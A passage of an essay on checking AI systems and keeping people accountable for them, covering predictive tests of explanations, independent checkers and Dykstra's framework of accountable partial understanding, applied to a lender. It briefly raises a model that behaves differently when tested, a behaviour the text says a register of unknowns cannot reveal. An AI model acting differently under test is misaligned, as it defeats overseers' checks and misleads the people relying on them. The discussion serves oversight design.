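Correct predictions can support a more general report. Suppose an interpreter claims that savings decide the outcome for a certain group, and predicts whether the decision will change on each of 20 altered forms. If its predictions were no better than coin tosses, it would get at least 19 right only about once in 50,000 tries. A score that high is therefore strong evidence that the report is useful for similar cases, and a person can see this without understanding the interpreter. She should choose the forms herself or at random, because the interpreter could choose easy ones. She should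 also include cases where a rival explanation predicts something different.

A report can predict every output and still be wrong about how the model works inside, as a table of 1,024 decisions shows. To support a claim about how the model works inside, researchers have to intervene there, preferably after predicting the result. People must also be able to understand the explanation. If it has 50,000 parts and only another machine can use it to make predictions, people have evidence that the explanation works but still don't understand the model.

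A second machine can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of false reports. If their failures are independent, only 1% of false reports get past both, but if they fail on the same reports, 10% still get through. Dykstra warns that two models with the same prompts, tools and data are redundant rather than independent. He recommends checking a machine's work with tests the machine didn't write and can't change, and having a separately controlled person or tool try to refute the work.

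*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives another reason to keep people involved. A machine overseer doesn't get tired, but people can notice what matters morally in a situation even when nobody could have written it down as a rule. The paper suggests that developers would probably have programmed these abilities already if they could be written as rules. This is a weak argument about neural networks, which learn many things that nobody has written as rules. The paper's point about responsibility is stronger, because a person can answer for a decision. But it also warns that a nominal supervisor may have too little time or understanding to intervene.

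### Accountable partial understanding

Dykstra assumes that nobody will fully understand the systems organisations already use. He proposes that organisations make their partial understanding *accountable* by stating its limits, supporting it with evidence and making someone responsible for it. His examples include a program that repairs faulty code and an update to a device that delivers insulin. Tests might show that the update fixes a security flaw without showing that the device still gives safe doses.

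He sets six conditions. The table applies them to a lender's network.

| Condition | What it could mean for the lender |
|---|---|
| Limited scope and explicit assumptions | The accuracy figure covers only employees, and assumes that the economy stays much as it was |
| Evidence that people can inspect | An auditor can examine test results without relying on the network's explanation of itself |
| Assigned responsibility | A named manager accepts the evidence and answers challenges |
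| Visible unknowns | A register records that nobody has tested the network on self-employed people |
| Usefulness for action | Staff can overrule a decision, and applicants know how to contest one |
| Maintenance over time | After retraining, the old test results no longer count until someone has checked them again |

Dykstra suggests two ways to test such an arrangement. An auditor can pick a decision and check whether each claim behind it can be traced to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. She can also deliberately change something, such as software the network depends on, and measure how long the organisation takes to notice that earlier claims may no longer hold.

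A register of unknowns partly answers the objection from changed conditions. If the lender has recorded that its figures depend on a stable economy, a recession gives staff a reason to stop using them before the defaults arrive. The register helps less with a model that behaves differently when tested. The lender can record that nobody knows how the network behaves outside tests, and can limit what it may decide, but the entry does not reveal the hidden behaviour. Dykstra acknowledges that any such register will be incomplete.

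The proposal also does not end the regress. Dykstra insists that an AI system may produce evidence but must not be the authority that certifies it, but leaves open exactly where to draw this line and how independent checks should work. Testing a claim by prediction or intervention is part of the answer, but the proposal offers no substitute for claims too broad to test this way.

The main advantage of an expert's approval over a record of reliability alone is that it assigns responsibility. An expert who signs a report can be questioned and may lose her licence, whereas a machine's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation arranges it. But naming a person is not enough. Dykstra calls a person who takes the blame for a system without being able to understand, challenge or control it a "liability sink". An operator who has ten seconds to approve a generated summary is an example.

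The proposal also depends on organisations being honest about what they don't know. Dykstra notes that competition and the fear of being sued encourage them to record too few unknowns and claim too much for their evidence. He calls the proposal a framework, not a finished method, and the measures he suggests still need trials in real organisations. If the proposal had been in place and worked as intended, Kathryn could have complained about her drug score to a named person with the authority to correct it, though that person would still have had to discover that the prescriptions were for her pets.
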